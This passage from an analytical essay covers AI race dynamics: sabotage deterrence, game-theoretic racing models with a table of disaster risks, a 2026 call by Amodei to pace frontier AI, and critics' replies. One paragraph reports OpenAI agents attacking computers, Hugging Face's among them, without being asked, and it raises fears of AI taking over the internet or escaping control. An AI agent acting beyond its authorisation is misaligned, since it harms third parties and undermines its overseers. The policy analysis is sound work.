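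One important weakness in the analogy with nuclear deterrence is timing. A nuclear state can retaliate after it has been attacked, but sabotage works only before the rival's AI becomes too powerful to stop. The saboteur must therefore notice in time, and there is no obvious event to watch for. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether the company is training a better chatbot or automating all its research.

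Sabotage might also fail. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states should not rely on it. A company can keep copies of its models in several places, and destroying one data centre may only delay the work. A threat to hack the rival's computers faces Green and Long's conceal-or-reveal problem. A threat to bomb them is technically easier to make credible, but carrying it out would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

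Sabotage strong enough to deter a rival may start the war it was meant to prevent. Repeated smaller attacks could still slow both sides and make each less confident of winning, much as espionage does now, but the result would fall well short of a stable balance.

### How racing makes teams careless

The argument so far assumes that the winner controls what it builds. If it does not, the race is also dangerous because a team that skips safety work may finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this danger with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

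Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety. The fastest team wins and builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The more enmity it feels towards the other teams, the less it values a safe victory by one of them. That victory is worth 0.5 to it at half enmity and 0 at full enmity, which makes a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

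The table shows the chance of disaster when skill can lie anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Three teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 50% | 19% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 53% | 23% |

Two teams that know nothing both choose full safety, because neither gains by lowering it. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent, but only nine in ten of those wins are safe, so its overall chance of a safe win falls slightly below 50 percent.

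Now suppose both teams know the leader is 0.3 ahead in skill. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the other team can win by choosing just under 0.5. With full enmity it will do so, because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 before the rival can no longer gain by undercutting it. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. A leader who is ahead by 1 or more can be perfectly safe, but close races are common enough to raise the average risk.

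More knowledge does not always raise the danger in the model. When skill ranges only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if teams know only their own skill, but 42 percent if they can see everyone's. The risk is still lowest, at zero, when teams know no one's skill, including their own. In all these versions of the model, lower enmity and fewer teams either make the race safer or leave the risk unchanged.

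The model also assumes that the fastest team always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager allow for luck, so a faster team is more likely to win but can still lose. The effect of openness then depends on the kind of race, and publishing what each side can do may make the race safer.

The more luck affects who wins, the less a team gains by giving up safety. In the older model, two teams with full enmity that know they are equally skilled undercut each other on safety until neither takes any care, and disaster is certain. If luck plays a part, and giving up 0.1 of safety raises a team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, both teams settle on a safety level of 0.5. If the same sacrifice raises the chance by only 5 points, neither team gives up any safety. The belief that a small lead decides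 everything is therefore dangerous in itself, because it makes each sacrifice of safety look more valuable.

Neither model gives the actual chance of an AI disaster. Real companies release many products instead of finishing one race, and they cannot set their level of safety directly. Customers and governments may also punish a careless company. The models are useful for identifying which changes should help, and their results suggest that governments should worry less about who is slightly ahead than about whether anyone can win by being careless.

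### Slowing down without falling behind

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also said that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

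His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify it.

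Amodei thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over China, because a Chinese lead might let China "militarily dominate democracies". If their lead is about seven months, democracies cannot gain that year or two without China's agreement, a longer lead, or a different definition of the lead.

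Parrack thinks the United States could safely slow research because its main advantage is in chips, which it would keep. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine. The United States could match China's research with half a unit and have 8.5 left for other work, 17 times what China would have left. Parrack also doubts that slowing down would cause much delay, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. His argument depends on export controls to preserve the chip advantage, and the United States has repeatedly changed its policy on them.

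Critics attacked Amodei's essay from opposite sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with President Trump that winning AI is what counts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but objected that the plan would let the industry regulate itself on terms that suited Anthropic. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have power because governments can punish the banks. He likened evaluators, who earn far less than the people they watch and may hope to join them, to the accountants who approved the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a fraud.

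Karpf is right that evaluators need legal authority. For example, Anthropic could remove the evidence behind the findings in METR's report on the company. But Amodei's first step still offers a way to check how careful a rival is, which is impossible in the race models. A company that knows others are taking care has less to fear from doing the same. It would be safer for evaluators to publish what they learn about safety than detailed comparisons of who is ahead.

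Another objection is that safety researchers may need better models to study, so slowing model development would slow their research too. Amodei accepted this for 2023, when he thought a pause would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models. Whether that would still be true after a year of slower progress depends on what they found in that time.

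Bauschard questioned Amodei's claim about Chinese domination, which did not specify what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He also noted that Amodei expects AI to become hard to control when he writes about safety, but treats it as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. The two fears can both be right if AI obeys its owners for a while and later escapes their control. But a greater danger of losing control makes winning the race less valuable.

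Rendall and colleagues' central argument against racing is that a state that races may lose, may provoke a war, or may win and then lose control of the AI it has built. Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead would help with the last danger, because the leader could use some of it to work on safety. In the race model, too, a large enough lead allows care, but a close race leaves less room for it. Racing for a large lead may push the rival to try harder and so produce a close race instead.

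Rendall and colleagues do not think a ban on superintelligence would last forever, since better methods would eventually let people build it on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in shared research on how to keep AI under control, which a state can begin without waiting for a treaty. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Sharing AI control methods would be harder if the same research also made models more capable.
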